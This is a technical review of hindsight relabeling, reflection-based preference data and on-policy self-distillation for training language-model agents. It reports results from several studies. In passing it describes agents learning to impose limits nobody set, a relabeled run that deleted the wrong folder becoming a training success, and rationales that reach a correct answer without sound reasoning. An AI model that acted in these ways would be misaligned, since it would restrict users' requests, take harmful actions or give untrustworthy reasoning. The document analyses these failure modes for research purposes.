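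AgentHER's pipeline accepted 2,144 of the 3,000 failed WebArena runs. These relabeled runs supply 81% of the instructions in the combined data, which also includes 500 successes. Ding grouped the instructions into 18 kinds of task to see whether adding the relabeled runs had narrowed the mix. The relabeled runs covered 14 kinds, compared with 11 for the successes. The three additions were price-range comparisons, searches across several sites or domains, and retrieval under a condition. The relabeled runs were also spread more evenly, with an entropy of 2.47 compared with 1.83, equivalent to about twelve equally common kinds instead of six.

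Relabeling therefore broadened the mix in this case, but only compared with the tasks the agent had already completed, which were a skewed sample of what users wanted. To test for the shift that Yang and colleagues describe, a developer would have to compare the relabeled instructions with the original ones.

*Spinning Straw into Gold* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) made a comparison of this kind. In its method, Hindsight Supervised Learning (HSL), a large language model reads each run and lists every goal the agent achieved, including goals it reached on the way to a success. A much smaller model then learns to imitate the agent's actions up to each goal, alongside ordinary demonstrations. The researchers relabel fresh runs throughout training so that the data reflect the agent's current abilities.

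In ALFWorld, a simulated household, the demonstrations contained similar numbers of one-object and two-object placement tasks. The relabeled data contained about twice as many one-object tasks as two-object tasks, since an agent trying to place two objects will often manage one. Tasks that involve examining an object under a lamp made up less than 5% of the relabeled data, because the agent rarely did this by accident. After training with 800 demonstrations, the agent completed all the one-object tasks but only 55% of the examination tasks. The shift in task proportions may have caused the low examination score, but examination tasks were rare in the demonstrations too, which could also explain it.

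To counter the shift, Li and colleagues draw some relabeled runs more often than others. If n of the T actions in a run were relevant to the new goal, its weight is

weight = (n/T)^0.8 × n

The first factor favors direct runs, and the second favors goals that take many steps. A run with 4 relevant actions out of 20 has a weight of 1.1, and one with 12 out of 15 has a weight of 10, so training uses the second run about nine times as often. Without this weighting, success in unfamiliar rooms fell from 96.3% to 88.1% when the agent had 1,600 demonstrations. The weighting made little difference in familiar rooms. It also can't supply examples of goals that the agent never reached.

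Yang and colleagues avoid the shift by keeping the original goal and completing the failed run. In one case, the task is to wash a pan and put it away on the dining table, but the agent leaves it on the coffee machine with the faucet running. A language model adds the missing steps of turning off the faucet, picking up the pan and putting it on the table. The goal is still one the developer chose, and the completed run also shows how to recover from a mistake.

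They put these completed runs into a household planner's prompt rather than training a model on them. Removing the runs lowered the planner's success rate in unfamiliar rooms from 19.0% to 16.3%. The researchers suggest that the runs help most on long tasks such as heating and cooling an object, but their results only partly support this. In familiar rooms, the runs raised success on cooling tasks from 10.3% to 21.4% but left success on heating tasks at 7.5%.

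### Constraints that disappear from the record

Broken constraints accounted for 30.7% of the WebArena failures. The easiest way to write an instruction that such a run satisfies is to leave the constraint out. In another of Ding's examples, a user wants a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has vegan menus and is open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. The agent finds no such restaurant, and the new instruction asks for the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. The judges note that the Michelin star and the closing time are "absent from the new prompt and therefore satisfied vacuously". They also cite the restaurant's rating of at least 4.5, which doesn't establish that it is the best-rated one.

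The checks on label quality can't detect this loss because the second judge and the students who rated the labels saw only the run and the new instruction. The students' 97.1% figure measures how often a run fits its new instruction, not whether that instruction preserves what the user cared about.

The data shows that constraints are lost, but the effect on the trained agent is inferred. An agent that imitates many runs like these might learn to return the nearest match and ignore the constraint. The preference pairs could counteract this, because they mark the run as a bad fit for the request that had the constraint. However, the two instructions in a pair can differ in many ways, so the pair doesn't clearly show that the constraint was the reason. The first version of the paper reports a gain of 9.8 percentage points for this type of failure, one of the largest, which suggests that any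 harm is smaller than the benefit. Counting how often the agent violates stated constraints before and after training would test this directly.

A developer could relax the limit in the new instruction rather than drop it, for example by asking for copper wire under $6. But a limit chosen after the price is known will always be met, so an agent trained on such examples would never see a case where the right answer is that nothing qualifies.

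### Reasoning and actions meant for another goal

AgentHER replaces the instruction but keeps the agent's reasoning. In the copper search, the agent may well have written that $5.30 was too expensive and that it should try another supplier. That reasoning makes no sense in a response to a plain request for a price comparison. A model that imitates it could learn to apply limits that nobody set, or to follow the user's request less closely. This risk, too, is an inference from how AgentHER builds its data.

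HSL measures a closely related problem, that the agent's actions were also meant for another goal. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to cool a cup and put it in a cabinet. It visited the microwave, later picked up a mug from the coffee machine, and put the mug in the fridge. The run was relabeled as an example of putting a mug in a fridge, for which the trip to the microwave was useless.

Li and colleagues have the relabeling model mark each action as relevant or irrelevant to the new goal. The irrelevant actions stay in the agent's history but are excluded from the loss, so the agent doesn't learn to repeat them. The table shows success rates in ALFWorld with 800 demonstrations.

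| Training data | Familiar rooms | Unfamiliar rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations only | 62.9% | 55.2% |
| With relabeled runs, all actions imitated | 62.9% | 58.2% |
| With relabeled runs, irrelevant actions skipped | 85.0% | 83.6% |

Almost all the benefit of relabeling depended on skipping irrelevant actions. With the full set of more than 3,200 demonstrations, the agent wandered less and skipping mattered less. Success in unfamiliar rooms was 78.4% with demonstrations only, 90.3% with relabeled runs in full, and 97.8% with the irrelevant actions in those runs skipped. AgentHER has no comparable step because its weights apply to whole runs. An agent that visits many web pages by mistake may resemble the weaker household agent. If so, masking individual actions could help AgentHER considerably.

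Another of these experiments, closer to AgentHER's design, relabeled only failed runs, each with the last goal the agent had achieved. With 800 demonstrations, this raised success in unfamiliar rooms from 55.2% to 67.9%. With the full set, success fell from 78.4% with demonstrations alone to 70.2%. That drop may be due to chance, because repeated training on demonstrations alone gave an average of 75.9% with a standard deviation of 4.3 points. But the larger gains clearly came from relabeling successes and intermediate goals as well. A capable agent fails less often, so a method that uses only failures has fewer runs to relabel.

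Across three training runs with the full set of demonstrations, HSL raised average success in unfamiliar rooms from 75.9% to 96.3%. The gain was much smaller in WebShop, where the average score rose from 62.6 to 66.5 out of 100. A shopping run ends with one purchase and can achieve only one goal, so it yields fewer goals for relabeling.

The relabeling model was right in 180 of the 200 cases that the researchers checked by hand. In one error, it said the agent had put a cool tomato in the fridge, when the agent had cooled the tomato but never left it there. Relabeling is fairly easy in ALFWorld because every goal, unlike requests to a web agent, fits one of six templates that the researchers could list in the prompt.

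Li and colleagues also point out that benchmarks treat all goals as equally valuable and safe, but outside benchmarks an agent might accidentally achieve something useless or harmful. After relabeling, a run that deleted the wrong folder becomes a successful example of how to delete that folder. They suggest scoring each accidental goal by comparing it with what the user asked for, and using a separate model to filter out malicious ones.

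### Running the agent again on the new task

An agent that achieved something once may not be able to do it again. Kirtania, Biyani and colleagues (2025) test this in *Improving Language Agents through BREW*. Their system summarizes a failed run and has a language model write a new task to match what the agent did. It then runs the agent on that task from the beginning and grades the result.

About half of the reruns passed, even though each task was written to suit the agent's own behavior. This suggests that a match between one run and one instruction is weak evidence that the agent can follow the instruction. The figure is approximate. Kirtania and colleagues began with equal numbers of passing and failing runs and report that about 66% passed after relabeling. If half of the reruns had passed, the overall pass rate would be 75% if the reruns replaced the original failures, or 50% if they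 were added to the original runs. Some reruns may also have failed because the new task was badly written.

Rerunning the agent on the new task removes the distortion that luck caused in the robot data, because the task doesn't depend on how the second attempt turns out. The agent's reasoning in the new run also addresses the new task. But the mix of goals still depends on what the agent tends to do, and the new instruction still lacks any constraint that relabeling dropped.

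BREW turns these runs into written advice that the agent can look up during later tasks, rather than training the model on them. ECHO, a prompting method, uses hindsight in a similar way. BREW draws notes on what to avoid from failed runs and notes on what to do from successful reruns. With BREW's best search method, adding relabeled runs raised success from 56.8% to 61.7% on OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks, from 59.1% to 62.5% on customer-service tasks, and from 46.8% to 48.5% on spreadsheet tasks.

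Relabeling also increased the number of model calls needed to build the advice by about 40%, so the extra practice may account for part of these gains. The advice also came from very few runs. OSWorld had 20 training tasks, of which about ten were relabeled. No experiment here tested how much reruns would improve a dataset like AgentHER's, which trains the model itself.

Reruns also take more time and need an environment the developer can reset. An OSWorld run takes about two and a half minutes, while AgentHER processes a stored run in about five seconds. If an agent places real orders or sends real emails, a second attempt might not be acceptable, and the stored record would then be the only data available.

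## Reflections and rewritten attempts used as the preferred answer

AgentHER keeps a failed run and changes its instruction. A developer can also keep the instruction and have a language model write a better run. The model's input usually includes the outcome of the first attempt, and often the correct answer as well. STaR trains a model on this kind of text without forming pairs, while EvoCUA turns it into preference pairs. ECHO adds it to the prompt without updating the model's weights.

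### Reasoning written with the answer supplied

STaR, the "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), starts with questions, their correct answers and a few worked examples. The model writes a rationale (step-by-step reasoning) and an answer for each question. If the answer is right, STaR keeps the rationale. If it is wrong, the model tries again with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint, and STaR keeps the new rationale if it arrives at that answer. STaR then deletes the hint, so the training example looks as if the model had solved the problem unaided. It fine-tunes the original model on all the rationales it kept and uses the fine-tuned model for the next round.

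Without hints, the model would learn nothing from the questions it gets wrong. With GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, hints raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 72.5%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose only from 10.1% to 10.7%. Hints added just 0.5% of the available problems to the training data, and the version with hints also trained for ten more rounds.

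STaR checks whether the final answer is correct, but not whether the reasoning supports it. Zelikman and colleagues found rationales in which the model claimed that the answer must have a certain property and asserted that the correct option had it, without further argument. A model guessing at random on a test with five options would also be correct 20% of the time.

### Preferring a correction to the failed attempt

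*EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained an agent that operates a desktop computer from screenshots. The method compares a failed run with a successful run on the same or an equivalent task. It finds the first step where the two runs take different actions from an equivalent computer state, and builds two preference pairs around that step.

One preference pair covers the step where the agent made a mistake. The rejected response is the agent's reasoning and action at that step, and the chosen response comes from the successful run or, if no step in that run matches, from a general-purpose model. A second pair covers the next step. Its rejected response continues as if nothing had gone wrong, and its chosen response is a written reflection that describes the unexpected screen and plans a recovery. DPO then trains the agent on both pairs.

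The reflection can be based on information available at the time of the decision, because the agent also sees the unexpected screen. The corrected action is riskier, because the choice in the successful run may have been lucky. The first difference between the two runs may also not be the mistake. For example, an agent might open a file from a menu instead of a desktop icon, which does no harm, and go wrong ten steps later.

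The 32-billion-parameter agent completed 56.7% of the desktop tasks in OSWorld. The model it was built from completed 41.0%, even with twice as many steps available. But training also included imitation of successful runs and online practice, so the gain doesn't measure what the preference pairs contributed.

Other developers build pairs from the reflections themselves. *Med-REFL* (2025) uses 33,000 pairs to train models on medical questions. Some of these pairs rank an effective reflection above an invalid one. *Q-Reflector* (2026) trains a model to judge a computer action from screenshots taken before and after it. The researchers sampled five responses for each of 880 actions and obtained 559 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect verdict. They ranked the responses by verdict alone and warn that a correct verdict doesn't guarantee a correct explanation.

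### Rewriting steps that the agent never took

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) describes ECHO, a method that writes runs that never happened. After an attempt, a language model summarizes what happened and lists goals that it could now work out how to reach. It writes short directions for each goal and stores them in a memory that the agent reads during later tasks. If the memory already has directions for a goal, ECHO keeps the shorter version.

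In one test, an agent in simulated rooms failed to pick up a grey key but saw a grey star on the way. ECHO wrote directions to the star. Reflexion, an older method that stores written self-criticism in the prompt, gave general advice about moving efficiently and picking things up correctly.

Hu and colleagues gave an agent 40 of these imagined plans, and it reached the goal with 34 of them. The agent strayed from the plan in four of the six failures, and the plan contained an impossible step in the other two. ECHO earned 80% more reward on average in these rooms than an agent without memory. In a simulated office, where the agent had to question colleagues, Reflexion was more accurate, but ECHO needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question than the agent without memory.

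The directions to the star rely on hindsight, but they are legitimate advice here because every task in an environment starts with the objects in the same places. The next time the agent needs the star, the prompt already contains the star's location when the agent decides where to go. If a developer instead trained an agent on those directions and sent it into new rooms, it would learn to walk northeast without any evidence that the star was there.

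### The faulty file

Suppose a user reports that exported dates are off by one day. Ten files in the project handle dates, and the report gives no clue about which one is at fault. A coding agent spends three steps searching, learns that the fault is in timezones.py, and opens that file on its fourth step. A model then reads this run and writes an improved version, which begins "the fault is probably in timezones.py" and opens the file immediately. Both versions fix the bug, so the developer marks the shorter one as chosen.

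An agent without that knowledge would have to guess. It would open the right file 10% of the time and otherwise waste a step before searching. On average, it would need 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.6 steps to open the faulty file, compared with 4 if it searched first. Guessing saves steps only if the agent is right more than 25% of the time.

The pairs don't show the problem with skipping the search, because the rewriter always knows which file contains the fault and the version without the search is always preferred. The right file varies, like the key hidden in one of two drawers, so the model can learn to skip the search without learning where to look. Training also makes the model less likely to carry out the search that found the fault.

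The same pair would be good training data if the user's report had included an error message naming timezones.py, because the agent would then have had a reason to open the file and no need to search. A reviewer therefore can't judge the rewrite without checking what the agent had seen before its first step.

### Asking instead of guessing

*ADAPT* (Patel, Puig et al., 2025) studied a similar problem with a simulated household assistant. The assistant had to prepare breakfast for users whose preferences, such as non-dairy milk, it didn't know. A teacher model that knew the preferences proposed a better action at each step of the assistant's own runs. But the teacher might propose adding almonds to the cereal when nothing the assistant had seen suggested that the user wanted them.

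Their method, Reflection-DPO, shows the assistant both actions and has it write a question that might have helped it predict the teacher's. The usefulness of the question is

P(teacher's action | question, history) − P(teacher's action | history)

with both probabilities taken from the assistant's model. If the assistant already finds the teacher's action more likely than its own, that action becomes the chosen response. Otherwise, the question becomes the chosen response if it is useful enough. If it isn't, the method uses the teacher's action when the assistant finds it nearly as likely as its own, and discards the step when it doesn't. The rejected response is always the assistant's original action.

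After training on about 5,000 examples, a 70-billion-parameter model satisfied 44.1% of preferences, up from 34.7%. With users who were not in the training data, it satisfied 42.9%, up from 34.3%. When the researchers trained it on the teacher's actions without the reflection step, the figure fell to 17.5%. An untrained model that never asked questions satisfied 27.5%, so a lack of questions can't explain the whole drop. Copying actions that depended on hidden knowledge seems to have lowered the score further.

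The trained assistant improved but burdened users more, asking about ten questions per task instead of two. Patel and colleagues note that their method doesn't penalize unnecessary questions. In a comparable pair for the coding agent, the preferred answer would be a search whose result points to timezones.py, and the rejected answer would be an uninformative first step.

### Correct answers with harmful reasoning

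The rewriter in the coding example also has to invent a reason for opening timezones.py. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of training a model on this kind of reasoning. Qwen3-8B, an open model, wrote two solutions to each of 935 math problems, one when given only the problem and one when also given the answer and asked for reasoning that reached it. The researchers kept only the correct solutions and trained a separate copy of the model on each set. They repeated the experiment with 379 programming problems.

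| Test | Trained on solutions written without the answer | Trained on solutions written with the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math (GSM8K) | 95.4% | 90.5% |
| Competition math (MATH-500) | 95.1% | 78.9% |
| Olympiad-level math (AIME) | 71.7% | 44.4% |
| Short programs (MBPP+) | 68.3% | 58.8% |

Before training, the model scored 95.2% on MATH-500. Training on solutions written without the answer left that score unchanged, while training on solutions written with the answer lowered it. A weaker model improved from 79.6% to 89.7% with solutions written without the answer, but only to 82.4% with solutions written with it. On multiple-choice tests, Lee and colleagues found no clear difference between the two kinds of solutions.

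The answer appeared in the first fifth of the reasoning in 47% of solutions written with access to it, compared with 27% of those written without it. To test whether this mattered, the researchers took the 438 solutions with early answers and deleted the line where the answer first appeared, usually about 1.4% of the text. Accuracy after training rose from 64.2% to 88.8%, compared with 94.0% for solutions to the same problems written without the answer. Although every solution was correct, stating the answer early caused most of the loss in accuracy.

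In a version closer to STaR, with hints only for problems the model had failed, training on the hinted solutions lowered the strong model's score by 4.0 points and the weaker model's by 1.5. STaR's original results are consistent with this, since CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test and GPT-J had little mathematical ability to lose. All of these experiments used imitation, so the size of the effect under DPO is uncertain.

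The wording of the request also matters. When the prompt showed the answer but told the model to work the problem out first and state the answer only at the end, accuracy on MATH-500 was 90.7% instead of 78.9%. With two more neutral instructions, it was 93.7% and 94.3%.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, are more skeptical of such instructions. They gave a model chat questions with finished responses and had it write the reasoning in between. They then measured how much the visible response reduced the model's uncertainty about each next token:

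dependence = average of H(next token | question, text so far) − H(next token | question, response, text so far)

H is entropy, which is higher when the model is less certain. Telling the model not to reveal the response until the end made it copy slightly fewer words but raised this dependence from 47.5 to 52.5 on the paper's scale. The researchers suggest that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid it.

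The two results are compatible because one measures accuracy after training on math and the other measures how much the writer relies on a long chat response. When Peng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the reasoning, the instruction slightly raised its score on single chat requests, from 50.8 to 51.5, but lowered its score on longer conversations from 38.2 to 35.5. An instruction to hide the answer can help, but withholding the answer is more dependable.

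### Corrections for mistakes the model no longer makes

A sound correction may still help little if the trained model makes different mistakes. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash solve math problems and then revise its solutions. Before training, the second attempts were 11.2 percentage points less accurate than the first, because the model often changed correct answers to wrong ones.

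The researchers then trained the model to imitate successful corrections. Second attempts were 14.2 points worse than first attempts when they selected revisions in the style of STaR, and 1.8 points better when they matched wrong solutions to separately written correct ones. That gain vanished when the researchers added examples in which both attempts were correct, and revising then never changed whether an answer was correct.

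One cause was a mismatch between the data and the model. During training, the model got better at correcting errors in a fixed set of old first attempts but worse at correcting errors in its own new ones. The other cause was that the model learned to give its best answer first and then change little or nothing.

An alternative, SCoRe, uses reinforcement learning on attempts that the model generates during training. The first stage improves the second attempt while keeping the first close to the original model's, which prevents the model from learning to leave its answer unchanged. The second stage trains both attempts and adds a bonus for improvement between them. After training, second attempts were about 4.4 percentage points more accurate than first attempts. SCoRe takes more computation than reusing a fixed dataset because the model has to keep generating and checking new attempts.

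Later methods for agents partly address the mismatch. Reflection-DPO corrects steps from the assistant's own runs, and Xue and colleagues collect new failures as their agent improves. The rejected responses then match the agent's real mistakes, but many of the chosen responses still come from a better-informed teacher or another run.

### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is to hide the answer and all later observations from the rewriter. A rewriter given only the bug report and a list of files could suggest a more focused search, but it could name timezones.py only by guessing. For problems the model can already solve, this requires nothing extra. For harder problems, it may produce no correct solution, which is why STaR used hints. Sampling ten attempts takes about ten times as long as sampling one. Zelikman and colleagues also found that sampling with more randomness produced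 more correct answers with bad reasoning, and that models trained on them did worse.

With a strong model, a few extra attempts can be enough. In one of Peng and colleagues' tests, training on the best of three ordinary attempts scored 46.7, compared with 44.0 for training on reasoning written with the response visible. Their own method scored 48.2. In it, the writer first produces an outline without results, such as "calculate the ratio", and then fills in the reasoning. A version with a specially trained teacher scored 55.1, but that teacher needs its own dataset and training run.

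*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) hides only part of the outcome. A reviewer reads the whole run but passes on just a short note about each step. "Search for the date function before opening files" would be a safe note for the coding agent. But the notes may include a corrected action, such as "open timezones.py", which would reveal the answer again.

Another remedy is to restore the environment to the disputed step and run the agent again. Xue and colleagues did this for some of their imitation data. They discarded cases where the restored computer didn't match the original, and sampled new continuations until some succeeded. Unlike ECHO's imagined plans, these corrections are known to work. This method requires environments that can be reset, and the researchers built a platform that can run more than 100,000 of them at once.

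However, keeping only the successful reruns selects for lucky guesses again. If the coding agent guesses among the ten files in each of ten reruns, it has a 65% chance of being right at least once, and that successful run would look just like the rewriter's version.

Comparing average results avoids this problem if the agent chooses the file afresh in each rerun. Replaying the command "open timezones.py" would succeed every time because the fault is always in that file, so averaging wouldn't remove the hindsight. If the agent makes its own guess, its average should approach 4.6 steps, compared with 4 for searching first. With about 20 reruns, that difference would be roughly two standard errors. Rerunning 5,000 disputed steps 20 times each would take 100,000 runs. At two and a half minutes per run, as in Kirtania and colleagues' desktop tasks, that is more than 4,000 hours of computer time.

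### Turning finished attempts into forecasts

A developer can also choose whether to use hindsight to train what an agent does during a run or only how it describes the run afterward. In *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), another model reads a successful run and replaces the agent's estimates of its progress with new ones. The agent then learns to produce such estimates during a run, so it may learn to call a step useless before it could have known that. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) instead trains a model only to write accounts of finished attempts, where knowledge of the outcome is legitimate.

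*Self-Retrospection Distillation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses finished attempts to train a model to forecast the pitfalls of a task. The agent attempts each task several times. For each failed attempt, the same model forecasts likely pitfalls from only the task and a description of the environment. A frozen copy of the model then receives the forecast, the finished attempt and the correct answer, and computes next-token probabilities at each position in the forecast. Training moves the model's probabilities toward the copy's, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning on the agent's actions. The method updates weights but creates no preference pairs. Its token-by-token training resembles methods that train actions from a known solution, but it applies only to the forecast.

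This limits what the model can learn from the faulty file. Suppose ten similar reports each have a different faulty file. The copy may favor a different file name each time, but it can repeat the warning that the fault could be anywhere and the agent should search first. The model has to write its forecast from the report alone, so it can at best approximate the average of the copy's predictions. In that average, the warning keeps a high probability, while each file name gets only about a tenth.

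With a 4-billion-parameter model, adding the forecasts to GRPO raised the WebShop score from 77.2 to 83.1 and success in ALFWorld from 67.8% to 71.0%. The effect was largest for a 2-billion-parameter model trained on programming. In 98% of its groups, every attempt failed, and with GRPO alone its success rate was 0% at the end of training. With the forecasts, it reached 60.6% on the training tasks. Part of this gain may come from the correct answers given to the frozen copy, since GRPO receives only a score.

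Zhang and colleagues compared eight variants in ALFWorld, and none improved on all six kinds of task. With one variant, average success rose from 62.8% to 68.5%, but success at placing two objects fell from 61.5% to 53.1%.

The agent doesn't have to write a forecast when it is in use. Writing one raised success by 5 points for one of four trained models and made little difference for the others. In one forecast the researchers examined, the model confused a limit on what the agent could carry with a limit on what the destination could hold. Further training can correct such an error, but an agent that reads the forecast before starting may act on the error for the whole task.

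## Models taught by a copy of themselves that has seen the answer

On-policy self-distillation uses hindsight to score a model's failed attempt, rather than to rewrite it into new text for the model to imitate. The model first answers a question. A copy of the model, with the correct solution in its prompt, then computes how likely it would have been to write each token of that answer, and training moves the model toward the copy's probabilities. The copy's only advantage over the model is that it has seen the solution. In August 2026, seven months after the first papers on the method, Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, put the number of works on it at more than 200.

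### A score for every token

The version called OPSD comes from *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026). The student sees a math problem x and writes an answer y. The teacher's prompt contains the problem, a reference solution s, and an instruction to solve the problem in its own way. But the teacher writes nothing. At each position in the student's answer, it only predicts the next token. The loss is the average gap between the two models' predictions:

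teacher's prediction = π₀(next token | x, s, the student's answer so far)

student's prediction = π(next token | x, the student's answer so far)

loss = average over positions of KL(teacher's prediction ‖ student's prediction)

The teacher π₀ is the model as it stood before this training, and it stays fixed while the student changes.

SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026), gives the teacher feedback from the environment instead of the reference solution. If the student's program crashes, for example, the teacher sees the error message. If another of the student's attempts at the same question succeeded, the teacher sees that attempt. SDPO's basic loss also puts the student first in the KL divergence, so the student can concentrate on some of the continuations to which the teacher gives high probability, whereas OPSD puts the teacher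 first, so the student has to cover them all.

In both methods, the direction of the push on a token the student wrote depends on

score = log(teacher's probability / student's probability)

Hübotter and colleagues show that SDPO works like reinforcement learning with this score as a separate reward for each token, instead of GRPO's single credit for the whole answer. The score isn't a preference pair, because there is only one response and nothing to rank it against. Nor does it depend directly on whether the answer was right, so tokens in a failed attempt can earn positive scores. (RELACE computes a similar ratio but uses it only to adjust credit from the final reward.)

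Suppose a student model gives the word "wait" a probability of 0.20 after an uncertain step. The teacher, with the solution in its prompt, gives "wait" 0.02. If the student writes the word, the word's score is log(0.02/0.20), or about −2.3. A number that appears in the solution might have a probability of 0.9 under the teacher and 0.3 under the student, for a score of log(0.9/0.3), or about +1.1.

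The second score can teach the student some mathematics if the number follows from the problem, but the first teaches it to doubt less. The teacher could do without "wait" because it had the solution, which the student won't have when it is deployed. The student can therefore stop checking its work even though it lacks the knowledge that made checking unnecessary for the teacher.

### Gains in mathematics and code

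Zhao and colleagues tested OPSD on three high-school math competitions. After 100 training steps, the average score of Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, rose from 37.1% to 42.5%. GRPO's best result was 37.7%. Larger models improved less with OPSD, from 61.2% to 61.4% with 4 billion parameters and from 61.8% to 63.4% with 8 billion. OPSD used one attempt of up to 1,024 tokens per problem, while GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each.

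Hübotter and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on competitive programming problems, with error messages and failed tests as feedback. The model solved 48.8% of the problems when trained with SDPO and 41.2% with GRPO, and SDPO reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter as many attempts. On science questions and tool use, where the environment reported only success or failure, the teacher saw a successful attempt instead. SDPO averaged 70.2% on these tasks and GRPO 66.6%, although GRPO did better on biology. SDPO's answers were also up to 11 times shorter.

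The comparison is strong because the researchers tuned an improved version of GRPO for it. It shows that hindsight about an attempt can teach a model more than a verdict alone can. But a shorter answer is better only if the text it leaves out was unnecessary.

### Fewer second thoughts

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) applied OPSD to five reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. All five got worse on the same three competitions. The smallest drop was 0.8 percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, and the largest was 6.4 points, for Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 17% of its original score.

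To find the cause, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with a larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, both with and without the solution in the teacher's prompt.

| Teacher | Student's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 37.2% |
| Larger model, problem only | 39.2% |
| Larger model, problem and solution | 35.0% |
| Copy of the student, problem and solution | 30.8% |

The larger teacher helped the students when it saw only the problem and hurt them when it also saw the solution. All the students wrote attempts of at most 4,096 tokens during training, so the short attempts can't fully explain the harm.

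These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, who improved the same small model with problems from the same collection. A likely reason is that Zhao and colleagues switched off the student's thinking mode during training and switched it back on for the tests. When Kaur and colleagues did this with a 4-billion-parameter model, its score barely changed, from 59.1% before training to 59.0% after. With thinking switched on during training, it fell to 53.2%. The harm therefore seems to come from applying the teacher's scores to the thinking. The two studies also used different divergences, which may explain why Zhao and colleagues found a gain while Kaur and colleagues found almost no change with thinking switched off during training.

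The losses appeared mainly when the models were allowed to think at length. The trained models scored as well as before or better with a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but the same or worse with 32,000 or more. A developer who needs quick answers might still want this training, but the training removes much of the benefit of letting the model think longer.

Kaur and colleagues then examined individual tokens. In one attempt that ended in a wrong answer, the student wrote "But wait". The informed teacher scored the two words −1.96 and −4.97, which means it gave "wait" a probability about 144 times lower than the student did. In an attempt that reached the right answer, the word "but" scored −12.70 at one point where the student reconsidered. A teacher without the solution tended to favor such words.

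Seeing the solution also made the teacher's predictions less open-ended for a reasoning model. The researchers counted the positions where even the most likely next token had a probability below 0.25, meaning the reasoning could go several ways. In the reasoning model's attempts, the typical share of these positions fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% once the teacher had the full solution. For an ordinary instruction-following model it stayed near 6%, which may be why OPSD harms those models less often.

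After training with the informed larger teacher, the student wrote "wait" 2.5 times per 1,000 tokens instead of 3.9. The five self-distilled models changed less, using words for checking 17% less often and words for backtracking only about 2% less often. A change that small can hardly account for the lost accuracy by itself. The models may also have stopped considering alternatives at points that no particular word marks. Kaur and colleagues say their evidence doesn't establish the cause.

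### More right answers, fewer ways to reach them

Hindsight can also narrow the range of solutions a model produces, even when every solution it learns from is correct. Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, studied the version of SDPO in which the teacher sees one of the student's own successful attempts. They derive the best policy under this objective:

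π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) · exp(A(y)/(1 + β))

A(y) = average over demonstrations d of log(π₀(y | x, d)/π₀(y | x))

A(y) measures how much more likely an answer y becomes when the model sees a correct demonstration, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original policy. The formula doesn't include whether y is correct. An answer becomes more likely by resembling the demonstrations, and most demonstrations use the method the student already prefers.

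Suppose a problem has an algebraic and a geometric solution, both correct, and the student uses algebra 75% of the time. Seeing a demonstration multiplies the odds of its method by 9, so an algebraic demonstration raises the odds of algebra from 3 to 27, and a geometric one lowers them to 1/3. Three-quarters of the demonstrations are algebraic, so the average shift in the log-odds is 0.75 × log 9 − 0.25 × log 9 = log 3. With β = 0, the odds of algebra rise from 3 to 9, and the student uses it 90% of the time. A second round, with demonstrations from the new student, raises algebra's share to 98%. Reinforcement learning that rewards both methods equally has its optimum at the original 3-to-1 ratio, although in practice it often narrows a model's answers too.

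Researchers detect the narrowing by comparing pass@1, the share of single attempts that succeed, with pass@16, the share of questions for which at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. On science questions, self-distillation raised pass@1 from 71.9% to 73.4% but lowered pass@16 from 83.6% to 78.5%, according to figures that Robert and Qader quote from Nicolicioiu and colleagues. The starting figures probably belong to a model trained with GRPO, because the untrained model, Qwen3-8B, averaged only about 48% on questions from the same benchmark in Hübotter and colleagues' tests. If so, both kinds of training improve the model, but it can solve fewer questions through repeated attempts after self-distillation than after GRPO.

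A second experiment shows why this can matter. A small model had to find paths through graphs with two targets, where some routes to a target were short and others long. The self-distilled model did well on graphs like those in training, and it did better than the alternatives on larger graphs when it had one attempt. The researchers then removed a connection on the way to one of the targets, leaving fewer valid routes. The self-distilled model solved none of these graphs because it had learned to rely on the easy routes.

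### Could the student have worked it out?

Researchers in robotics had already described a more general problem, the *imitation gap*, which arises when a teacher acts on information that the student can't observe. The student can't reproduce the teacher's choice in each case, so it learns an average of the teacher's choices across the cases that look the same to it.

In the previous section's example, the coding agent had no evidence about which of ten files was faulty. A teacher that knows the answer opens the right file with probability 0.90, searches with probability 0.09, and divides the remaining 0.01 among the other nine files. Under OPSD's loss, the best student copies the average of the teacher's predictions across the ten possible answers. It opens a file at random 91% of the time and searches 9% of the time, although searching first would be faster.

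If the teacher and student swap places in the divergence, the best student instead follows the average of the teacher's log-probabilities. It searches about 81% of the time, because searching is the only action the teacher gives a moderate probability whichever file is at fault. But if the teacher gave searching a probability of 0.001, the student would search only about 4% of the time.

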